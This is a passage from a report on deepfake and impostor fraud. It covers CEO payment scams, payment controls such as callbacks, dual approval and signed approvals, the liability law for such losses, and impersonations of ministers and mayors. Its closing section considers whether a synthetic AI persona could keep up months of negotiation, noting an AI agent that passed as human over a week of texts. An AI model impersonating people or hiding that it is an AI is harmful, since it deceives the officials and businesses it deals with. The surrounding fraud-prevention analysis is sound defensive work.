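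| Share of tested calls that are fake | Fakes caught per 10,000 calls | Genuine callers flagged | Share of flagged calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 1,110 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 97 | 1,099 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 972 | 999 | 49% |

In each row, failing the test multiplies the odds that a caller is fake by about 9 (97.2% divided by 11.1%). If the odds were tiny before the test, they are still small after it. A company should therefore save the test for calls that are already suspicious for another reason, such as a request to pay an unfamiliar account or an instruction to tell nobody. It can identify those calls without analysing the picture.

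Passing is stronger evidence, since it divides the odds of a fake by about 32. If one in ten suspicious calls were fake, about one in 290 callers who passed would be fake. On a $10 million payment, that still leaves an expected loss of about $35,000, far more than it costs to telephone the executive. Fraudsters can also try again elsewhere. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of passing, they would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and the group in the Manhattan indictment allegedly targeted thousands of companies.

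### Asking the boss to take the test

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a chief executive on a video call has not agreed to follow instructions, and an accounts clerk may hesitate to ask one to cover an eye and look left. The fraudsters who targeted Arup relied on the same reluctance. *GOTCHA* rates its challenges partly by whether they are appropriate to request, but none of these studies measured whether an employee would be willing to ask a superior. An impostor can also refuse and blame a bad connection, as a genuine executive might.

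A company can set its meeting software to issue a challenge whenever someone asks for a payment above a certain sum. The employee then doesn't have to decide whether to test the caller or appear to accuse anyone, and the chief executive will know the rule in advance. If the caller refuses or fails the challenge, the payment should wait. At the Brno error rate, one genuine executive in nine would fail, so the company also needs a way to confirm requests outside the call. If that method is reliable, the company could use it first and skip the challenge.

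### What a passed check proves

A caller who passes a liveness check is probably a live person in front of a camera. To confirm that the face is the chief executive's, the company has to compare it with a picture it trusts. Without that comparison, an impostor posing as an outside lawyer could pass the check with his own face.

The result also applies only to the moment of the test. A check on the Arup conference would not have helped the employee identify who sent the text messages that followed it.

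Passing a detection or liveness check doesn't show that the caller has authority to order the payment or is telling the truth. At Fideuram, the head of treasury received the request from the bank's real chairman, who would have passed any test of his face or voice.

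## Which checks stop the money when the fake is believed?

Once an employee believes the fake, only a check that doesn't rely on that employee's judgement of the caller can stop the payment. Companies have several such checks, most of them older than deepfakes. These checks test the instruction, the recipient's account or the approver's authority, so a more convincing fake does little to defeat them. When they fail, it is often because the person doing the checking has also heard the fraudsters' story.

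### Calling back on a known number

In a callback, the employee hangs up and calls the executive on a number the company already holds. This takes a few minutes and some nerve, and it delays the payment if the executive can't be reached. It works even against a perfect voice clone, because the fraudster doesn't normally control the real executive's phone.

Victims have uncovered some of the largest frauds by contacting the real boss, but only after the money had gone. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a chief executive in Singapore who took a WhatsApp call on 9 April 2026 from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters. Police don't mention a deepfake. The caller put him in charge of an acquisition, and he told his finance chief to arrange the funding. Between 13 and 17 April the company sent $36.3 million to two local accounts. The chief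 executive discovered the fraud when he then checked the acquisition with the real chairman. At Arup, too, the employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, after 15 transfers. Either check would have saved tens of millions of dollars if made before the transfers.

A callback fails if the fraudster supplies the number. In *Apache v. Great American*, which a US appeals court decided in 2016, an employee of the oil company Apache called the number on a letter that seemed to come from a supplier. The person who answered confirmed the supplier's supposed new bank account, and Apache sent about $7 million to it.

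A callback also fails if it reaches someone the fraudsters have already deceived. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2023, fraudsters had persuaded a couple to move £700,000 to "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The calls established only that the instructions were hers, which was never in doubt. In the Singapore case, the finance chief could have called his chief executive and received an honest confirmation too. The call has to go to the person whose authority the payment ultimately relies on, in that case the chairman.

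### Why two approvals can be worth only one

Dual control takes a second person's time and delays payments when that person is away. Its value depends on how often the second person would catch a fraud that the first missed.

Suppose a company uses two checks, and each misses 20% of frauds. If the checks are independent, the second misses 20% of the frauds that get past the first, so 4 of every 100 attempts succeed. If the same deceptions defeat both checks, every fraud that gets past the first also gets past the second, so 20 of every 100 succeed, even though the company has the same checks and the same signatures on file.

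The combined miss rate of two checks is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate among the frauds the first missed. A company that tests each check separately will not measure the second rate. It may also overestimate the benefit of a third approver, who adds almost nothing after hearing the same story from the same source as the first two.

The impostors who defrauded Fideuram raised that number deliberately by sending the head of treasury a WhatsApp message before the deceived chairman, Paolo Molesini, contacted him. Suppose that, of the false requests that had fooled Molesini, the treasury head would have missed 20% without the message and 80% with it (both figures are invented). The chance of getting past both men then rises from 4% to 16%. A call to the treasury head's own chief executive would have exposed the message, and a call to Intesa's chief executive would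 have exposed the acquisition.

Fraudsters used a similar method a decade earlier without a deepfake. According to the court record in *Medidata v. Federal Insurance*, an employee of the American software company Medidata told a man posing as a lawyer in 2014 that she needed two colleagues to approve the payment he requested. All three then received an e-mail in the president's name asking them to process it, and the colleagues approved $4.8 million. When the fraudsters asked for more two days later, one colleague noticed an odd reply address, and a message to the real president ended the fraud. Dual control can therefore still work when the same deception reaches every approver, but less reliably than if their approvals were independent.

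Ed Holmes, a fraud lawyer, suggests that two-step verification of payment instructions might have prevented Arup's loss. That is plausible only if the fraudsters could not have manipulated the second step too, but police said the fake finance chief had also contacted other staff in Hong Kong. A company can make the second approval more independent by requiring the second approver to contact the source of the request separately. It can also have a standing rule that confidentiality agreements never prevent approvers from asking about a payment, so that fraudsters cannot use secrecy as an excuse.

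### Checking the account and slowing the payment

Checking the recipient's account is useful because fraudsters need one that they control. British banks offer Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer has entered with the name on the account. It takes seconds and is effective against false supplier invoices. In 2018 an American company, Studco, received an e-mail with new bank details for its steel supplier, Olympic, and sent about $550,000 to an account that did not belong to Olympic. A name check would probably have caught the mismatch.

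The same check is weak against a fake secret acquisition, because the payer expects an unfamiliar name. Fraudsters can open an account for a shell company and give the victim that company's real name. The Star's *Three teens including a Malaysian arrested in Singapore after duping US remitter* (2026) reports that police allege three teenagers set up shell companies with corporate accounts at the bank DBS, and that an American firm sent $2.89 million to one of them. Before making a large payment, a company can ask who owns the recipient and how it is connected to the deal. That may take days, but in a genuine acquisition the company's lawyers should already know the answers.

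A company can also hold the first payment to any new recipient, perhaps for a day. At an interest rate of 4%, holding $10 million for a day costs about $1,100. The more serious risk is missing a deadline on a real deal, which the company can usually avoid by registering the recipient early. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request. Two days passed between Fideuram's first payment and the warning from Banco BPI, and nobody at Fideuram appears to have called Intesa's chief executive in that time. A small test payment is no substitute for checking, because it will reach the fraudsters' account without a problem.

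A payment limit that no executive can waive caps the loss. The company's bank limits payments to new recipients, and any increase takes effect only after several days. An employee can then truthfully tell an impatient boss that the payment is impossible today. Fraudsters can split the money across several transfers, as they did with 15 at Arup and 11 at Fideuram, so the limit has to cover the total sent to all new recipients over a week or so. The limit protects a business with small, regular payments much better than it protects a private bank, which needs a high limit for its ordinary work.

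### Secret words and signed approvals

Colleagues can agree on a secret word in person and ask for it whenever someone requests an unusual payment by phone or video. This costs almost nothing. But people forget words they never use, and an impostor may get the word from an employee by asking the employee to prove their identity first. If colleagues agree on the word by e-mail, anyone who reads that e-mail knows it too. The biggest weakness is probably that a junior employee may accept "I can't remember, just send it" from a supposed chief executive, so the company needs a rule against paying without the word.

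When a payment requires an approval signed with a cryptographic key, staff don't need to judge what a caller says. The executive has a phone or small device containing a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. When a payment needs approval, the device displays the amount and the recipient's account. If the executive agrees, the device uses the key to compute a signature from those details. The payment system then uses a matching public key to confirm that this device signed this exact payment. Changing one digit of the account number makes the signature invalid, and copying the executive's voice and face doesn't help an attacker produce a valid one.

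The company has to buy and register the devices, and executives have to use them even when they are in a hurry. The method fails if fraudsters deceive the person who holds the key. Molesini might well have signed the Fideuram payments, because he thought the deal was real. Requiring Intesa's chief executive to sign would have stopped the payments. An impostor could also ring the help desk in the executive's voice and ask it to register a replacement device.

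### After the money has left

When these checks fail, the victim's bank can send the recipient's bank a recall, a request to return the payment. The recipient's bank may be reluctant to take money from its own customer just because another bank asks. The FBI therefore advises victims to ask immediately for a recall and any indemnification documents, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses if the request proves wrong. Police can also ask banks to freeze the accounts the money has reached.

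A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 shows how quickly this has to happen. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, describes the sequence. On 24 March a multinational company's finance director received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer called him about confidentiality, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent just over $499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a local corporate account.

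The fraudsters moved more than $494,000 of it, about 99%, to accounts in Hong Kong. On 27 March they asked for another $1.4 million, and the finance director became suspicious and told HSBC. The bank immediately notified Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, which traced the money and contacted its counterpart in Hong Kong. On 28 March the Hong Kong centre withheld everything that had arrived there, and Singapore police seized the remaining $5,000 or so. The police call this a recovery, but their account doesn't mention the money being returned to the company.

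The fraudsters' second request probably saved the company, because the finance director might not have called the bank that day without it. It also helped that the money had moved only once. If the fraudsters had divided it among several countries or converted it to cryptocurrency, the police would have had to trace and freeze each part separately.

| Fraud | Sent | From payment to discovery | Recovered or frozen |
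|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore finance director, March 2025 | $499,000 | 1 day | All |
| Singapore commodity trader, April 2026 (altered supplier e-mail) | $6.6 million | 1 day | All |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | €95.2 million | 0 to 2 days | €55.7 million (58%) |
| Singapore company with false chairman, April 2026 | $36.3 million | 0 to 4 days | $20.8 million (57%) |
| Arup, January 2024 | HK$200 million | about 1 to 2 weeks | None reported |

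The pattern fits the advice to act within hours, but five publicised cases are too few to show how much each hour of delay matters, and police have more reason to publicise recoveries than failures. A larger sample comes from the FBI, whose recovery team tried to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and secured $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. That rate overstates a typical victim's chances, because the FBI received over a million complaints that year and the team probably acted mostly on those that arrived early.

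One victim's report can also help the next victim. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to an account that the FBI's team had reported to the recipient bank the month before. That bank had frozen the account, so it asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. They were fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

Payments abroad require the same cooperation across borders. By May 2026, FRONTIER+, the network through which Singapore and Hong Kong worked together, included anti-scam centres from 14 law enforcement agencies. Singapore police used a separate INTERPOL channel, I-GRIP, to recover the full amount in a case worth more than S$300,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than SGD 300,000* (2025).

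### Who bears the loss

A company that can't recover the money usually bears the loss, because in law it made the payment. In the United States, the main rules for wire transfers between businesses are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under New York's version, published in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a payment order counts as the customer's own if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency, which governs when one person can act for another. An employee whose job is to send payments will normally bind the company, even if a fake chief executive gave the instruction.

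The company might argue that nobody with real authority approved the payment, but the bank can still hold it to the order if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* reproduces an exception, but to use it the company must prove that nobody it had entrusted with payment duties caused the order, and in CEO fraud such a person usually did. The company's case is even worse if it refused a reasonable procedure the bank offered and agreed in writing to be bound by a weaker one.

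New York tightened its definition of a security procedure on 3 June 2026. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025) lists callbacks and identifying words among the methods, but requiring payment orders to come from a known e-mail address or telephone number is not enough by itself. The change helps a company whose bank accepts a forged order from outside, but does little when the company's own employee logs in and pays.

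The recipient's bank is also hard to sue. In March 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against Studco, the company that had tried to pay its steel supplier. The court held that the credit union that received the money was liable only if it actually knew that the name and account number didn't match, not if it had negligently failed to notice.

English law reaches a similar result. In *Philipp*, the Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out its customer's clear instruction, even if the payment is unwise. A bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent is defrauding the customer. But that rule concerns dishonest agents, so a company whose finance employee honestly believed the fake probably can't rely on it. The court left open whether the bank in the case, Barclays, should have tried sooner to recall the money, so a bank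 that is slow to attempt a recall may still face a claim.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of such frauds, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the scheme covers only payments within the United Kingdom by individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Arup would not have qualified, because it was too large and its money went to accounts outside the United Kingdom. Even if it had qualified, the cap would have limited its claim to well under 1% of its loss.

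The scheme's results suggest that banks prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams sent through Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, although it could not precisely separate the scheme's effect from other causes. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that losses to CEO fraud fell to a record low in 2025. The regulator plans a formal consultation on the scheme in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The consultation responds to concern about inconsistent treatment of consumers, so large companies shouldn't expect much from it.

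Insurance covers some of these losses. The British energy firm defrauded in 2019 got its €220,000 back from its insurer, but a company can't assume that an ordinary policy will pay. Crime policies often cover "computer fraud", and American courts have disagreed about whether that includes a payment an employee was tricked into making. Medidata won its claim because the fraudsters had manipulated its e-mail system to make their messages appear to come from the president. Apache lost because the court considered the fraudsters' e-mail incidental to the payment. A fraud carried out mainly by telephone may be closer to the one in Apache's case.

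Cyber policies often cover mainly the cost of a break-in, so they may not cover the loss at a company like Arup, whose internal systems nobody compromised. Many insurers sell an extension for "social engineering", meaning fraud by persuasion, but its limit is often far below that of the main policy, and some insurers pay only if the company made a callback. For a payment of $10 million or more, the extension may cover only a small part of the loss.

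### How official guidance compares with the cases

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering, issued an alert about deepfakes in November. Most of it concerns false identity documents and the accounts criminals open with them, and it mentions fake executives only briefly. FinCEN recommends multifactor authentication and live audio or video checks, and warns that an impostor may claim technical glitches to avoid a live check. These measures help a bank verify a customer's identity, but they wouldn't have stopped the payments from Fideuram or Arup, whose own employees gave the instructions.

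The alert is more useful for identifying suspicious accounts. Its warning signs include rapid transactions by a new account and hard-to-reverse withdrawals made straight after a deposit. In the case of the three teenagers, DBS staff called the police after the account holder tried to withdraw $2.56 million of the money. Like Banco BPI's warning to Fideuram, this check did not depend on the victim's own checks.

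Singapore's guidance fits these frauds more closely. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025) came out on 12 March, twelve days before the fraudsters first contacted the finance director. It told companies to verify urgent transfers through established channels and to examine video calls for signs of manipulation. The advice police published after his case repeats only the first recommendation. Verification should take priority because people are poor at detecting deepfakes.

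The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, followed with a paper for financial institutions in September 2025. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025), it responds to a surge in incidents, including impersonation scams, and also covers the threat to biometric authentication. The law firm Linklaters' *Singapore* briefing calls its standards "extremely high". A related page, the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, recommends detecting anomalies and promptly reviewing transactions that don't fit a customer's profile. A bank that did this well might have questioned eleven large payments to new recipients in three days, regardless of who had approved them.

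The Singapore police advise employees to verify an instruction directly with "the relevant departments or personnels". This leaves a gap, because in the April 2026 fraud it could have meant checking with the chief executive, who had been deceived.

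## What has happened when impostors posed as officials or called them?

Fraudsters have also posed as government ministers to get money from business people, and at least three of these frauds worked. In other cases, impostors contacted officials while posing as foreign politicians. Several officials talked to the impostors, but no published case ended with an official signing an agreement.

### The French minister in a silicone mask

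From late 2015, fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages in the Middle East. According to the BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions*, someone claiming to be a close adviser rang first and arranged a conversation with the "minister". France officially doesn't pay ransoms, which explained why the state would need private money and keep the matter secret.

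The group made its calls by telephone until an early target demanded to see the minister, according to The Irish Times' *How fraudster who wore silicone mask of French minister stole millions*. It then bought a silicone mask of Le Drian's face. For Skype calls, a man wearing the mask sat in a copy of a ministerial office, with flags and a portrait of the president. He was badly lit and some distance from the camera, the connection was poor, and the calls were short. In liveness-check terms, this was a presentation attack carried out without AI.

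The group approached more than 150 people in about 40 countries, and three are known to have paid. One of them, Corinne Mentzelopoulos, the owner of the Château Margaux vineyard, agreed to send nearly €1 million after the caller promised that the Banque de France would repay her. He rang twice more to ask for another €5 million. She grew suspicious because he didn't understand a reference to a preparatory course that she and Le Drian had both taken, and kept mentioning Czechoslovakia, which ceased to exist in 1993. She cancelled the transfers, but it was too late.

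The other two were the Aga Khan, leader of the Ismaili Muslims, and the Turkish businessman Inan Kirac. The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’* reports that Kirac learned he had been scammed some time after paying, when he asked French friends and the ambassador.

Estimates of the total range from $65 million to €80 million. The Aga Khan sent almost €20 million, but three of his five transfers were blocked, so he lost only €7.7 million. Adding the €5.95 million from Mentzelopoulos and about €41 million from Kirac brings the total to roughly €55 million. At 2020 exchange rates, that is close to the $65 million AFP reported, so the higher estimates probably include the blocked transfers.

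A Paris appeal court upheld the convictions of Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch in September 2020 and sentenced Chikli to ten years and Lasarevitsch to seven. Calls in Le Drian's name had started again in early 2019, while Chikli was in prison, and police arrested three other people near Tel Aviv, so the fraud evidently didn't depend on one skilled impersonator.

### An Italian minister's voice

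In February 2025 a group told almost the same story while posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister. La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong* (2025) describes how a supposed ministry official, "Giovanni Montalbano", contacted large companies to arrange an urgent conversation with the minister. The false Crosetto then claimed that journalists had been kidnapped in the Middle East and that the Bank of Italy would repay the companies within days. Another impostor posed as a general.

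The callers used software that displayed the ministry's number on the target's phone, according to la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025). "Montalbano" asked for the management of the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica to call back on a Belgian number, claiming the minister was at a NATO meeting in Belgium. Anyone who called that number would have reached the fraudsters.

Only Massimo Moratti, former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is known to have paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the callers allegedly asked him for another million.

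Crosetto described how the fraud came to light in a post translated in Coinlive's *Sophisticated Scam Targets Prominent Italians Using AI Voice Technology*. A friend rang Crosetto to ask why the minister's secretary had wanted the friend's mobile number when Crosetto already had it. About an hour later, Crosetto heard that a businessman he didn't know wanted to speak to him. The businessman rang and described a very large transfer he had made to the "general". Crosetto told him it was a fraud and alerted the police. Crosetto didn't name the businessman, who was almost certainly Moratti.

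Moratti got his money back. Police traced it to the Netherlands and froze it, and by 20 February banks were returning it to Italy, according to ANSA's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). Milan prosecutors placed two Dutch account holders under investigation, and investigators thought the two might be working for others.

The evidence that the callers used a cloned voice is weak. *Italian Police Freeze Cash From AI-Voice Scam That Targeted Business Leaders* (Nath, 2025) attributes the claim to Crosetto himself. La Repubblica reported at the time that investigators were giving little attention to AI, and that the callers might have used software to disguise their voices. Moratti said everything had seemed real. But if he was the businessman Crosetto didn't know, he had probably heard the minister only in public broadcasts, and a competent impression might have been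 enough to convince him.

### The Zoom call with Singapore's prime minister

The Singapore fraud of 2026 used more elaborate video, and there is better evidence that it involved a deepfake. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message with the photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. It told the victim to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email in Wong Hong Kuan's name asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It came from an address at Proton, a public email service, and included a letter of guarantee with the prime minister's forged signature, which promised that the government would repay the victim within 15 business days. The victim also signed a confidentiality agreement.

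He then joined a Zoom call that seemed to include the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. He was introduced as one of the private-sector participants. The apparent officials gave a briefing, and the fake prime minister closed by acknowledging his attendance. Afterwards, a fake lawyer persuaded him to pay, and he sent at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) to a company's bank account in several transfers.

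The Singapore Police Force obtained footage of the conference and published its findings in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The speech didn't match the speakers' lips, the backgrounds were distorted, and all the speech came from one Zoom account, regardless of who appeared to be talking. Police concluded that the fraudsters had added false speech to prerecorded video.

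The footage makes this case stronger evidence than Arup's that a prerecorded meeting can work, and it shows that the recording needs little personalisation. The fraudsters knew in advance who would attend, so they could prepare the prime minister's thanks.

The victim felt something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May, after the money had gone. The Singapore Police Force had warned of this kind of fraud eight days earlier. Victims in earlier cases had discovered the fraud when they checked with the person impersonated or when the fraudsters demanded more money. Police have charged three people with SIM card offences connected with those cases, and the charges remain allegations.

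### Why private money for the state is a good story

All three stories give the victim a reason to accept the same odd features that a secret acquisition explains in CEO fraud. A senior official supposedly can't be seen to make the payment, so a private person has to make it quietly. The promise that a central bank or government will repay the money makes the request look like a short loan, so the victim has no reason to complain until the repayment is late. A supposed aide makes the first contact, as a real minister's aide would.

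These frauds also reach people who have fewer checks on their payments. A French executive who recognised the false Le Drian told The Financial Times that the victims were wealthy people with limited corporate structures around them. A billionaire can send €1 million without the colleague's approval that a company treasurer normally needs. In Italy, most known attempts failed because secretaries refused to connect the caller to the head of the company.

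Prior contact with government may make people easier to deceive. Singapore police noted that the fraudsters seemed to target business professionals who had dealt with officials before, and who would therefore have less reason to doubt an invitation from the cabinet office. Knowing the impersonated official well makes deception harder. The false Le Drian addressed an African president with the formal *vous*, although the president and the real minister used the familiar *tu*, a mistake the president could have noticed without any technical skill. The BBC identifies the president as Macky Sall of Senegal, while The Irish Times identifies him as Ali Bongo of Gabon.

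### The false mayor of Kyiv

In June 2022 an impostor posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. Vienna's mayor, Michael Ludwig, spoke to the impostor on 22 June, noticed nothing wrong, and issued a press release with photographs of the call. The mayors of Berlin and Madrid spoke to him two days later and became suspicious.

The Berlin call is the best documented. Babel's *The mayor of Berlin talked to the fake mayor of Kyiv* reports that the two sides had arranged it at the start of the month and that it lasted half an hour. In DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022), a spokesperson for the mayor, Franziska Giffey, describes the first 15 minutes as completely unremarkable. The supposed Klitschko asked how Berlin was coping with Ukrainian refugees. He then brought up refugees claiming benefits dishonestly,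 asked for help sending young men home to fight, and finally asked for advice on holding a gay pride event in wartime Kyiv. The call ended early, and Ukraine's ambassador confirmed that Giffey had not spoken to Klitschko.

Madrid's mayor broke off his call after a few minutes. Budapest's mayor ended his after several "strange, suspiciously provocative questions", he wrote in a post quoted in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022). Ludwig later said that his conversation had covered no tricky topics, according to *European mayors duped into calls with fake Kyiv mayor* (Local 10, 2022). The fake that fooled him was presumably about as convincing as the one Giffey saw two days later. The impostor's questions seem to have given the fake away in Berlin, which suggests that a more patient impostor could have gone undetected there too.

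The call was probably not a deepfake, although Giffey's office described it as one. The journalist Daniel Laufer compared five published images of the call with an April interview with Klitschko on YouTube. Klitschko's expression and the background exactly matched frames of the interview. Laufer also found none of the faults around the moving head that face-generating software would probably have left. He suggested that someone had cut the interview into short clips and played them in a new order during the call. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, agreed that it was not a true deepfake. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022).

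Unlike the fake in the Singapore conference, this one could hold a conversation, presumably because an operator was talking while the clips played. The impostor asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although Klitschko speaks fluent German. He claimed that some of the staff around him didn't understand German. Interpreting would have helped conceal the trick, because Giffey heard the interpreter's voice for much of the call and pauses seemed natural.

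### Calls and messages to national politicians

The most likely case of a live deepfake used against an official is the call to Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee. The New York Times and Punchbowl News reported on it in September 2024, based on a warning that Senate security staff had sent to other offices. Cardin's office received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had left his post as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. On the video call, the man looked and sounded like Kuleba, whom Cardin had met before. He asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

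A live face swap with voice conversion would explain the call well, but nobody has published a recording or a technical analysis. The Klitschko case is a reason for caution, because Berlin's officials were also sure they had seen a deepfake.

A few months earlier, Britain's foreign secretary, David Cameron, had exchanged messages and held a brief video call with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine, the Foreign Office said in June 2024. Cameron grew suspicious after the call, when the impostor asked for other people's contact details. The Foreign Office did not say how the impostor had produced the video.

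In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor avoided live conversation and used an account on the messaging app Signal to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department thought the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. An official described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

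Coinlive reports that in early 2025 Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, received AI-generated voice messages from someone posing as a foreign leader, along with a request for a donation. She became suspicious and alerted the authorities.

| Impersonated person | Contacts | Sought | Obtained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Drian, from 2015 | Over 150 targets; repeated calls to some, short video calls | "Ransom" money | About €55 million | Victims' doubts, then arrests |
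| Crosetto, 2025 | Several calls over days | "Ransom" money | Nearly €1 million, later recovered | Call to the real minister |
| Lawrence Wong, 2026 | Messages, one Zoom meeting, false lawyer | "Emergency" funding | S$4.9 million | Contact with the real cabinet secretary |
| Klitschko, 2022 | One call per mayor; a few minutes to half an hour | Apparently embarrassing remarks | Conversations and a press release | Odd requests; in Vienna, later publicity |
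| Poroshenko, 2024 | Messages and one brief video call | Contact details | Conversation | Request for more contacts |
| Kuleba, 2024 | Email and one video call, length unpublished | Views on missiles and the election | Conversation | Odd questions |
| Rubio, 2025 | Voicemails and a text; at least five targets | Information or account access | Nothing reported | Not published |
| Foreign leader, Thailand, 2025 | Voice messages | Donation | Nothing reported | Suspicious request |

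### Has any official signed a commitment?

The nearest known case came early in the Le Drian fraud. According to the BBC, investigators believe that Chikli first tried to make the Tunisian government pay for Tiger military helicopters it had never ordered. He allegedly demanded millions of euros, using a contract that seemed to carry Le Drian's signature. Somebody recognised the forgery at the last moment. The BBC doesn't mention a Tunisian signature, and the attempt relied more on a forged document than on a fake face.

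None of the other impostors is known to have asked an official to sign anything. The false Klitschko seemed to want embarrassing remarks, and the false Rubio apparently wanted information or access. The lack of a signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that officials would refuse to sign one, since hardly any impostors are known to have asked. Governments may also keep successful deceptions secret, and undiscovered ones can't appear in the record. In the best-documented cases, each official had at most one conversation with the fake, so these cases provide little evidence about an impostor who keeps up contact for months.

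A forged agreement would have limited legal value. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a negotiator normally has to show "full powers", a document in which a government authorises them to act. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, so an impostor couldn't bind Ukraine by pretending to be its foreign minister. However, the convention excuses presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers from showing full powers, and impostors often imitate them. A deceived official might also release money or share a document under the supposed agreement before anyone asks whether it is valid.

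### Which official routines caught the fake?

Governments can do the equivalent of a callback by asking the other country's embassy whether a request is genuine. In Berlin, this check worked quickly, but it came only after the call. Ukrinform's *DeepFake technology dupes Berlin, Madrid mayors into thinking they speak with Klitschko* relays Klitschko's statement that the requests had come from a false email address. Berlin had arranged the conversation with the impostor weeks ahead, so there was ample time to call the ambassador first. The planning may even have made the call seem more official.

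Checking through an embassy takes time and depends on staff being able to reach the right office. Politicians who are used to messaging each other directly may find it fussy. That habit helps an impostor on Signal, since the foreign ministers in the Rubio case could not treat informality alone as a warning sign. A ministry can still allow informal contact but require confirmation through the embassy before anyone discusses confidential matters or agrees to anything.

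Having staff present helped less than one might expect. Giffey's spokesperson said afterwards that the person "sitting across from us" had looked exactly like Klitschko. More than one person therefore believed the fake, and they also accepted the interpreter. Staff are more useful if one of them has the job of checking the caller rather than keeping the conversation going. That person could have asked why a fluent German speaker needed an interpreter and phoned the embassy while the mayor talked. Secretaries in the Crosetto case had a simpler task, because they could refuse the call before anyone heard the minister's voice.

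Officials often write a summary after a call, and this can expose a fake if it reaches the person who was impersonated. Ludwig's press release was public, but two days later the impostor still spoke to the mayors of Berlin and Madrid. If Vienna had sent a summary to Klitschko's office at an address it already held, his staff could have replied that no call had taken place. A summary sent in reply to the original invitation would have gone to the impostor, who could have confirmed it.

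A written follow-up is best at protecting agreements, because officials can wait for the reply before doing what they promised. It can't recover information already disclosed on the call. To protect information, officials have to confirm the caller's identity before the conversation begins, even when the first 15 minutes are likely to be ordinary.

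## Could a synthetic persona keep up a negotiation for months?

The impostors who called mayors and ministers had to keep up the deception for one conversation, and the Fideuram fraud took three days. A synthetic persona negotiating a lease or supply contract with a government would have to keep it up for months. None is known to have done so, but there is evidence on most of the skills it would need. People have held remote jobs under false identities, and an AI agent has passed as human in a week of text messages. AI agents can also bargain about as well as trained students, though automated fakes are weakest on live video.

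### What months of talks demand

In CEO fraud, an employee needs only an amount, an account number and a reason to hurry before making the payment. If a synthetic persona claimed to represent an investment fund that wanted to lease a port terminal, the officials responsible for the port would need far more information before signing, and they would have time to ask for it.

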